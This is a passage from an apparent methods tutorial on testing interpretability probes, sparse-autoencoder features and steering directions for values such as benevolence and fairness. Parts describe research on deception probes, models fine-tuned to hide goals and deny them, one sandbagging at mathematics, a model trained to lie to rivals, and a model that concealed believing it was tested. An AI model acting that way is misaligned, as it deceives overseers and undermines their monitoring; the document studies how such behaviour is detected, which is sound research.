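Liga and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, to tell which standard a verdict called for, and it did as well on random attention heads as on the ones they had located. A probe can be accurate because the hidden states encode the value, because they encode a shortcut that predicts the same labels, or because the probe learned the task from its training examples with little help from the model. Even if the hidden states do encode the value, the model may not use it.

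Small datasets make this worse. Reblitz-Richardson trained each of the six moral-foundation probes on 64 sentences, using hidden states with 2,048 coordinates. A linear probe on these has 2,049 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labeling of 64 sentences, so only accuracy on held-out sentences is informative. Each foundation had 16 held-out sentences, so a single sentence changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

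A probe's direction can also be unstable even when its accuracy is good, which matters if researchers later use that direction as a value vector. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times, trained a new probe each time, and compared its direction with the original. He considered the direction stable if the average cosine similarity was above 0.8.

Testing on held-out examples does not expose a shortcut, because examples from the same dataset usually share it. The checks below change the labels, the test examples or the prompts so that a probe that reads the value would give different results from one that relies on the shortcut.

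### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model of the time, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For comparison they made a control task with the same 45 labels, but gave each word in the vocabulary a label at random. "Dog" might have label 31 wherever it occurs, and "run" label 12. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is

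$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the neural network also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Limiting the size of the network's hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

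Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut. A search for the layer that best encodes benevolence could similarly mistakenly pick an early layer because vocabulary is easiest to read there.

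*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an unnatural exercise in memorising, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity is misleading. Its method gets the language model itself to give the part of speech, without a separate classifier, and reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels. Selectivity would rank it the worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The control task assumes that hidden states contain nothing relevant to the random labels, but hidden states identify the word, and the word alone determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone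 who already has the hidden states. This number rises if the probe has to be complicated or needs many examples.

A value label applies to a whole text, so random labels for single words are a poor control for a value probe. The random labels should instead depend on the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when patched into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control assigns the same random label to all states at a position, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

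The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

Researchers could run the same test on a benevolence dataset built from 40 scenarios, giving a random label to each scenario instead of each position. A probe that learns these labels easily can recognise scenarios. If it also does no better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each scenario, it has probably learned nothing about benevolence.

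### Text baselines

A text baseline makes the same prediction as the probe without using the model's hidden states. Researchers train it on the same examples and labels, but its input is either word counts or the output of a separate text encoder. The text encoder is harder to beat because it captures some meaning as well as vocabulary. It also suits probes that predict which of two tasks a model prefers.

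In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used three such baselines. Their probes read three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained the probes and baselines on 1,600 requests and counted an answer as correct only if it got all three properties right. Guessing would do this 12.5% of the time.

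| Method | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Text encoder (E5) | 84.13% | 37.27% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |

On ordinary requests, predictions from word counts alone were right 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the probe. Reporting only the probe's accuracy would make the hidden states look far more informative than they had been shown to be. The second test set has 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probe's lead over the best baseline was 22 percentage points, up from 8 on ordinary requests, and probes on three other models did about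 as well.

The probe therefore uses information that the baselines miss. Misleading words affect it too, since it lost a third of its accuracy. A stronger text encoder might close some of the remaining gap, because the comparison only rules out cues that these three baselines can use.

Choo and colleagues also gave each model four worked examples and asked it to classify the requests itself. Llama got all three properties right for 68% of ordinary requests, while the probe did so for 94%. So information can be easy to read from a model's hidden states and still be missing from its answers, at least with this prompt. The researchers did not test whether the models use the information when they choose a tool.

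Sometimes the text baseline shows that a dataset can't be used to tell whether a probe reads more than word choice. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts that several studies had used to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A classifier using word counts separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" marked the tests, and words such as "write" and "message" marked ordinary use. Models may still represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, but a high probe score on these prompts is little evidence that they do. If word counts separate a set of benevolent and selfish texts this well, researchers need to replace the texts before trying to improve the probe.

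### Separating the format from the concept

Evaluation prompts also differ from ordinary ones in format. Many are multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, while users write freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it is an evaluation by having a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, the study used opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension dataset.

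Devbunova first trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. A second probe used paired training, in which each class included both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
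| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the benchmark layout. It classified nearly all the reformatted requests as evaluations and every casual evaluation prompt as ordinary use. It still classified almost all user requests as ordinary use when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, so it was not detecting formality in general.

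Paired training removed the layout as a shortcut, but this doesn't prove that the second probe learned the concept of evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise user requests from that one collection. When Devbunova tried both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, neither classified any prompt as an evaluation. These prompts exist to test models, so the second probe seems to have learned something narrower than the concept of evaluation.

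In a study of benevolence, tone could be a shortcut for the probe, as format can be. If all the benevolent responses are warm and all the others are cold, the probe may learn warmth instead of benevolence. Adding curt offers of help and warm refusals to the training data stops warmth from predicting the label. Testing the probe on text from a new source shows whether it has learned another shortcut.

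### Keeping the surface and removing the property

Devbunova's reformatted requests also work as a stress test because they keep the surface of the training examples but remove the property the probe is meant to detect, so any alarm is a false positive. Gupta and colleagues, who ran the tests with the sincere but mistaken peasant, built similar stress tests for deception. They took two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on a model instructed to complete facts honestly or dishonestly, and the other on role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie.

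Both probes raised false alarms on 87 to 100% of responses in four tests:

- *Sarcasm*: the model calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown", with obvious irony.
- *Wrong answers only*: the user asks for a false answer as a game.
- *Counterfactual*: another harmless setting for false statements.
- *Recital*: the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse, and repeats the line it was given.

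Three other tests gave false-positive rates below 36%. In two of them, the model paraphrased or translated a liar's words, and in the third it spoke as an alien new to Earth. In the medieval peasant test, the false-positive rate was 96% for the role-play probe and 4% for the other probe.

A probe that recognised only the content of lies should have reacted to the paraphrases, which keep the liar's message, so the pattern rules out that explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false statements or a connection with the subject of deception. The alien results fit the false-statement explanation, since in the example given the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The tests show that these probes do not isolate an intention to deceive, but because the tests differ in several ways at once, they do not settle what the probes detect instead. The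 researchers limit the finding to these probes and this model.

A similar set for benevolence could include a translated charity appeal, an actor reciting a kind line, and a swindler's kind words to a victim. A probe that responds to all of these is detecting kind language. One that responds only when the speaker puts someone else's welfare first is a better candidate for detecting benevolence, though it could still represent the model's understanding of other people's motives. Bluntly worded offers of help are an equally useful test because they are benevolent without sounding kind, so they show how often the probe misses benevolence.

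### When two properties always go together

Stress tests work only if someone has thought of the other property the probe might have learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) analyses "perfect aliasing", in which two properties have identical labels throughout the training data. Accuracy on such data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

In Jayabahu's experiment, a prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks the model for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

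| Speaker | Secret bit (truth) | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The truth and the prescribed answer are then the same column of numbers, so the "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" are one probe with two names. The names conflict only when the researcher tests it on rivals. Let *s* be the probe's score, and let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be random rival conversations in which the bit is 1 and 0. Leaving ties aside,

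$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P\big(s(x_1) > s(x_0)\big), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P\big(s(x_0) > s(x_1)\big) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A score of 0.1 as a truth probe is therefore the same result as 0.9 as a prescribed-answer probe.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, a single bit, on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only have found a copy of it. In a version where a model had to work out the bit by comparing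 two numbers, a probe could read it by layer 24, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it.

Aliasing does not determine what a probe will do, and the result is not always reversed. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth.

The experiment also shows a problem with training a new probe for every condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about lying to rivals. For one of them, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on rivals and a probe kept from a reference instruction scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. The hidden states were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Researchers who compare a value across personas or prompts also have to choose whether to retrain the probe. Keeping one probe is not always better, since one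 of Jayabahu's kept probes fell to 0.282 on the version with an inferred bit, where new probes reached 1.000. Reporting results from both kinds of probe makes it easier to see whether the hidden states or the probe changed.

A probe meant to detect a value can easily learn a correlated property instead, because in ordinary chat data the response that helps someone often also follows the instruction and has the warmest wording. The following four responses to a neighbour who needs a lift to hospital would separate these properties.

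| Response | Helps the neighbour | Follows the instruction | Is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to help, it kindly agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Told to keep its own plans, it curtly agrees | Yes | No | No |
| Told to keep its own plans, it curtly refuses | No | Yes | No |
| Told to help, it tenderly refuses | No | No | Yes |

Any two columns agree in two rows and differ in the other two, so no property predicts another if there are equal numbers of each response. An unlisted property, such as length, could still correlate perfectly with helping.

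The labels themselves can cause aliasing. Many value studies use a language model to judge which texts express a value, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. If the judge tends to mistake warmth for benevolence, a probe trained on its labels will learn the same mistake, and testing the probe on held-out examples labeled by the same judge won't reveal it. Judges can also differ widely. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of responses, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Human ratings of a sample would help show what the judge responds to.

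### How the contrast prompts shape a direction

Noël's main experiment studies difference-in-means directions, which is what most value vectors are. To find such a direction for evaluation awareness, researchers contrast prompts that present a task as a test with prompts that present it as ordinary use. Each presentation can be worded in many ways, so Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs, using the same tasks for every pair.

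Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings, but on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. A direction can therefore barely change when a researcher changes the examples, yet still depend heavily on how the researcher phrased the contrast.

Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing the pair of wordings could reverse the relationship between model size and the direction's score, with correlations ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and both results fall within this range. Extreme correlations arise easily with only four models, but the trend for each pair was similar when Noël split the test items in half, so it was not just noise. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Using more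 wordings would have made the comparison between models more reliable, while adding test items would hardly have helped. Noël estimates that ranking models takes about nine wordings, even on a favourable assumption about how much the models differ.

Noël also adapts the control task to directions that involve no trained classifier. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ are the hidden states for the two versions of item *i*, the control direction is

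$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{b}_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}$$

When every $s_i$ is +1, this is the ordinary difference in means. Random signs use the same data but remove the consistent contrast. A reanalysis of published results for four models found that directions built with random signs reached 70 to 116% of the reported scores. One reason is that the score was the best over all layers, so even a meaningless direction had many chances to do well.

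The control works for any value vector computed from paired texts. A researcher would compute many random-sign versions of the benevolence vector and check that the real one separates new texts much better than they do. To claim that one model encodes benevolence more strongly than another, the researcher would also need to prompt for benevolence in several ways and should report the score for each.

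### Tests in which the text cannot reveal the label

Some probes pass a much harder test. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 conversations labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. The training conversations themselves show what is false, for example because the assistant contradicts something it said earlier. The researchers then tested the probes on conversations that don't show what is false.

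One test used eight versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When two of these versions deny having the same goal, one may be lying and the other telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning left out, conversations containing lies have the same form as those containing honest denials, so a text baseline has almost no way to tell them apart. A probe still separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

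The result is good evidence that the probe reads something about the model and not only the text. The probe also could not have simply learned which version was which, because its training data did not include these denials. The researchers also compared each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last.

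It is less clear what the probe reads. After each denial, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". As a baseline, they checked which reply the model gave the higher probability. The baseline did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. The probe may therefore read much the same tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" that researchers could measure without looking inside the model.

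The probe scored 63% on the version that had learned to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this version may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. In support, they report that the probe reached 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but if a failed test can mean that the belief was missing, the test is a weaker check on the probe.

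One version promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with users on the free tier. The probe identified its false denials to business customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.7%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users has no such goal, and so is not lying. A probe for a value could likewise detect it in one persona of a model and not in another.

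### What carries over from deception to values

Some of these lessons apply fully to values because they are purely logical. If two properties, such as truth and obedience or benevolence and warmth, have the same labels in all the training data, no accuracy score can show which one the probe has learned. Selectivity and text baselines also work for any label. The error rates do not carry over, so there is no reason to expect a benevolence probe to call 94.5% of warm refusals benevolent. The risk is similar, though, because benevolent text tends to have a recognisable tone, just as benchmark questions have a recognisable layout.

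The main difference is that Jayabahu knew the secret bit and Hollinsworth and colleagues knew each model's hidden goal from its fine-tuning, while most value studies label texts by whether they express a value. A good enough reader could always recover that label from the text alone, so even an excellent probe may show only that the model represents what the text expresses. A test for a standard that the model uses needs labels that describe the model. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to choose answers based on other people's welfare and another to choose them based on the user's approval, then test whether a benevolence probe can distinguish the copies when both give the same answer in the same words.

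Even then, the probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Jayabahu added the direction from the probe trained on both allies and rivals to the hidden states of the Gemma model that always lied. That probe had read the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, according to what it allows researchers to claim:

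- *Behavioural evidence* shows what the model does in a specified setting, such as how often it recommends the drive to hospital.
- *Functional evidence* shows a reliable effect outside the model, such as people acting more generously after taking its advice. If the effect is on people, the evidence normally has to include people.
- *Causal-mechanistic evidence* shows why the model behaves as it does, and requires an intervention and tests of rival explanations.

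A study need not gather these kinds of evidence in order, and behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model. But probe accuracy is only a correlation, so it is not enough to show that a component makes the model choose benevolently. Gupta and colleagues cite work on a direction for refusal as an example of sufficient evidence. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests and left their general abilities almost unchanged.

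## Testing whether a learned feature follows a concept or its words

Researchers choose the property a probe is trained to detect, but they have to work out what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to after it has been learned. A label such as "fairness" is therefore a guess based on examples that activate the feature, and those examples are full of words that go with the concept.

### How a feature gets its label

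The usual method is to look at the texts that activate a feature most. Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through each model and, for each feature, ranked them by its highest activation on any token. From each of the top 40, they extracted the peak token and the 64 tokens on either side. They then asked GPT-5.1 to describe what the passages had in common and to assign a moral foundation only on strong evidence. But a feature for the word "fair" and a feature for fair treatment could have almost the same top passages, because people who write about fair treatment tend to use the word.

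The second method finds the words that a feature promotes in the model's output. Each feature has a fixed vector, and multiplying it by the matrix that turns final hidden states into next-word scores gives a list of these words. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, applied this method to features for informal language, one of which promotes "dudes", "funky" and "homie". The method can only return words, so it reveals little about a concept without a typical vocabulary, and about half of the features they examined gave lists with no visible pattern. The lists can also mislead. One feature separated slang from literal usage in Hebrew and Russian but not in English, yet it promoted English words such as "crazy" and "gonna".

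### Why sparsity may favour cue words

The features themselves may lean towards words, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue with a simple model. They treat the hidden state of a text that contains reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in such texts, such as "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for the many ways of phrasing and ordering the reasoning. It varies at random across *m* other directions, and its average squared length is 1. A sparse autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty λ on the size of the activations. If its features match these directions exactly and the directions are orthogonal, the best activation for a coordinate $c_j$ of the hidden state is

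$$z_j = \text{sign}(c_j)\,\max\left(|c_j| - \lambda/2,\; 0\right)$$

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *m* is 100 and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue has a coordinate of 1, which shrinks to 0.7. The reasoning is just as large in total, but each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1, so only a value more than three standard deviations from zero remains nonzero. The autoencoder keeps 49% of the cue's squared length and less than 0.3% of the reasoning's.

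Fairness could have the same structure, since the word "fair" recurs while fair arrangements vary widely. But the argument depends on the concept being spread over many directions. If the language model represents fairness along a single direction, the penalty disfavors the concept no more than the word. Ma and colleagues use the theoretical model to motivate their experiments, which test the features directly.

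### Inserting a feature's words into unrelated text

Their first test has four steps.

1. *Select candidates.* They took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 general web texts, cut to 64 tokens each, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100.
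2. *Find each feature's words.* For each candidate, they listed the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts.
3. *Insert them.* They put a few of these into the web texts, for example three tokens at the start or scattered through the text, or one three-token phrase. In another version they added the words that usually come before the token.
4. *Classify the response.* They computed *d* again, now between the web texts with and without the insertion. A statistically significant *d* of at least 0.8 made a feature "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially" so and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly" so. The rest were "context-dependent".

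Counting weak responses, this token injection activated 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and reasoning texts. In the 14 configurations with Gemma 3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model, 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates counted as fully token-driven.

The procedure tends to overstate how much a feature depends on particular words. It classifies each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, so a feature has several chances to look token-driven. The effect size, *d*, also compares the response only with the feature's variation on web text. If a feature is almost inactive on web text, *d* can be large even when the inserted words produce only a small fraction of the activation that real reasoning does. A feature that encodes reasoning might well respond a little to "therefore". Reporting the activation after insertion as a share of the activation on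 real reasoning would distinguish a slight response from a full one.

### Searching for counterexamples

At most 20 context-dependent features from each configuration went on to a second test. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some texts that activated it, and proposed what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text that has the pattern but contains no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original texts. A false negative is a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but changes the wording, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each.

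Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, and it rejected 236 with high confidence. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems. These features had passed the injection test because they respond to a style of writing that a few inserted tokens do not reproduce.

This is strong evidence against the labels of these features but weaker evidence about the models. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning could still depend on many features together, or on features that mix a cue with part of the reasoning. The same language model also proposed the patterns, wrote the counterexamples and judged the results. The activation thresholds constrain its choices, but whether a paraphrase preserves the reasoning is still a matter of judgment.

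In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Running the test on a "fairness" feature

Suppose a feature is more active on stories about dividing things fairly or unfairly than on stories about the same people with nothing to divide. Its top tokens are "fair", "equal" and "deserve". A researcher could insert these words into recipes and bus timetables. Any misplaced word might raise the activation, so as a control the researcher could insert three random words of similar frequency into other copies of the same texts.

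Inserting "unfair" into a football report can make the report partly about fairness, in which case a feature for the concept should respond too. Inserting "wait" would not cause this problem. Using the words in another sense, as in the second row below, is safer.

| Text | Fairness at issue | Fairness word |
|---|---|---|
| Four friends picked apples all day and took equal shares, which was only fair. | Yes | Yes |
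| Mix equal parts flour and sugar, then take the cake to the county fair. | No | Yes |
| Four friends picked apples all day, and one of them took the whole crop home. | Yes | No |
| Four friends picked apples all day and drove home in the rain. | No | No |

A feature for the concept should be active on the first and third texts, and a feature for the words on the first and second. If the feature's highest activation on the original stories is 12, the recipe counts as a false positive when its activation is above 6, and a paraphrase like the third text counts as a false negative when its activation is below 0.6. Activations between 0.6 and 6 are inconclusive. People who do not know the purpose of the test should confirm that the paraphrases still describe something unfair.

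The researcher should also run the counterexample search on a feature whose meaning is clear, such as one active on all French text. If the language model's counterexamples appear to refute that feature too, the search is too lenient for its results to count against the fairness feature.

### Features for informal language

Kialy and colleagues set out to find features that track register, and they controlled the words as in the county fair example. Each target word in their 8,621 English, Hebrew and Russian examples has a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in a sentence about the London fire and in "That movie was straight fire". For each feature of Gemma-2-9B-IT, they subtracted the share of literal uses on which it was active from the share of slang uses, then kept the 100 features with the largest difference in each language. Ten features were in all three lists at layer 20, and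 nine at layer 9. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. One of the shared features was active on 41% of slang tokens in English, 43% in Russian and 13% in Hebrew, and on at most 1% of literal tokens in each language.

The researchers then steered the model with the average of the ten layer-20 vectors. In six languages that were not used in the selection, including Thai, Georgian and Amharic, the average formality of the output fell from 0.55 at the strongest formal setting to 0.25 at the strongest informal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets of ten random features, tested only in English and German, had almost no effect on formality. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation 0.62).

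A feature that detects particular words could not recognise and produce informal text across languages. The spelling of "dudes" does not help recognise Hebrew slang, and writing informal Thai requires Thai expressions. About 10% of the steered completions switched language, mostly to English, but the rest became informal in the language of the prompt.

Transfer across languages therefore rules out that a feature follows particular words, but not that it follows tone, since the informality features also transferred. A fairness feature that works in nine languages might still respond to indignation, which all nine can express. Even the informality features may respond to more than informality. Slang uses of "fire" and "sick" also express enthusiasm, and the words promoted by one shared feature include "awesome" and "coolest". Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two senses of a word can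 differ in topic, emotion and social stance. To separate tone from fairness, a researcher needs descriptions of fair and unfair divisions in each language, with both kinds written calmly and angrily.

### What the moral-foundation directions establish

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models have an organised internal representation of the moral foundations and do more than imitate moral language. They base this on directions, features and steering in 14 models.

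The researchers computed each foundation's direction from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts with an AUROC above 0.55. The separation was modest, with the best model averaging 0.66. They also picked the layer where each direction separated the posts best, which raises any direction's score, as Noël's random-sign controls showed.

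The controls rule out several other explanations. The scenarios have the same format and similar lengths. The breaches of social convention are violations too, so the directions must contain more than general disapproval. The directions are unlikely to reflect compliance with a request, because no prompt asked for a value. They also exist in base models, so they do not depend on the assistant persona that later training creates.

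Sentiment scores only partly rule out tone as an explanation. A standard sentiment score averaged +0.21 for the loyalty scenarios, −0.19 for authority and +0.01 for social conventions. The five directions therefore cannot all encode the same negative tone, but the authority direction could still include some negative tone. The scores are also a poor measure of seriousness, and watching someone suffer is more serious than breaking a dress code.

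The most plausible remaining explanation is that the features track the topic of the text, and their labels support this. For each foundation, the researchers chose the ten features at each layer whose vectors were closest to the foundation's direction. The labels for care include "physical suffering" and early childhood development, and those for authority include mentions of governments and the founding of institutions. A model needs such features to follow a news story, whatever its values. The features also inherit any shortcut in the direction used to select them. The researchers also compared the features with words from a dictionary of moral terms, but a feature that tracks only moral vocabulary should do well on that check too. The recipe and apple thief examples would be a harder test.

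The five labels may also overstate how many separate things the models represent. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance between their posts was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

To steer the models, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the hidden state at the end of a questionnaire item, then computed the model's expected rating from its next-token probabilities. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. Steering with the ten selected features had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. At the strengths used, steering with the full directions lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked, so general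 damage to the model does not explain the result.

The directions clearly affect how models rate moral statements, but a direction for the topic of suffering could also raise agreement with statements about suffering. Answering the questionnaire also does not require the model to give anything up. The researchers steered at the layer where the score rose most, so a fair comparison would also apply random directions at the layer where they raise the score most.

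### Tools that describe hidden states in words

Newer tools describe a hidden state directly, without a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state into text, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. The descriptions became more informative during training, although training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

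A description that mentions fairness needs the same corroboration, because the word could help rebuild the hidden state whether the model is weighing a fair outcome or only reading about one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers worry that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activations. An evaluation of how well these methods detect values could start with the apple stories. If a tool reports fairness for the recipe but not for the story in which one friend takes the whole crop, it is describing the vocabulary rather than the concept.

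## Intervening on a component and choosing the controls

A feature can respond to unfairness in the story of the apple thief without affecting what the model writes next. Researchers can test whether it has an effect by patching it, removing it or steering with it, and these three interventions support different conclusions.

### Patching, removal and steering

Activation patching copies a component's output from the model's run on one prompt into its run on a paired prompt. If this shifts the answer, the component carries some of the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a prompt that produces a behaviour into one that doesn't shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows what is necessary to keep it.

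Redundancy can make the two results disagree. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the information that someone is comforting the child, and later layers need only one of them. Copying either head's output into the run about mocking restores the favourable verdict, but spoiling one head's output in the run about comforting changes nothing.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and second prompt can also change the results, and gave tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push the model into abnormal states.

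**Removal** deletes a component's contribution. For a direction with unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, the new hidden state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Ablating a direction subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it. Researchers often do this at every layer and token, because later layers could otherwise write the information back. If the behaviour weakens, it depended on something along that direction. However, some of the damage could come from creating a hidden state that the model may never produce by itself. Setting the component to its average over many prompts, as Liga and colleagues did with attention heads, reduces this risk.

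**Steering** adds the direction instead:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

The number α sets the strength and sign of the added vector. If the output changes, adding the direction is enough to change it, but the model may never use that direction without the intervention. The same α can also be a small change in one layer and an overwhelming one in another, because the typical length of hidden states differs between layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the hidden states at that layer.

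### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any push this large would move the score | Tone, topic and anything else close to the value vector |
| Random subspaces of equal rank (the same number of dimensions) | Deleting any set of directions this large would do the same damage | The deleted directions may support a general skill, such as giving numerical answers |
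| A sweep of strengths | The result depends on one lucky setting | A score for tone would rise just as steadily |
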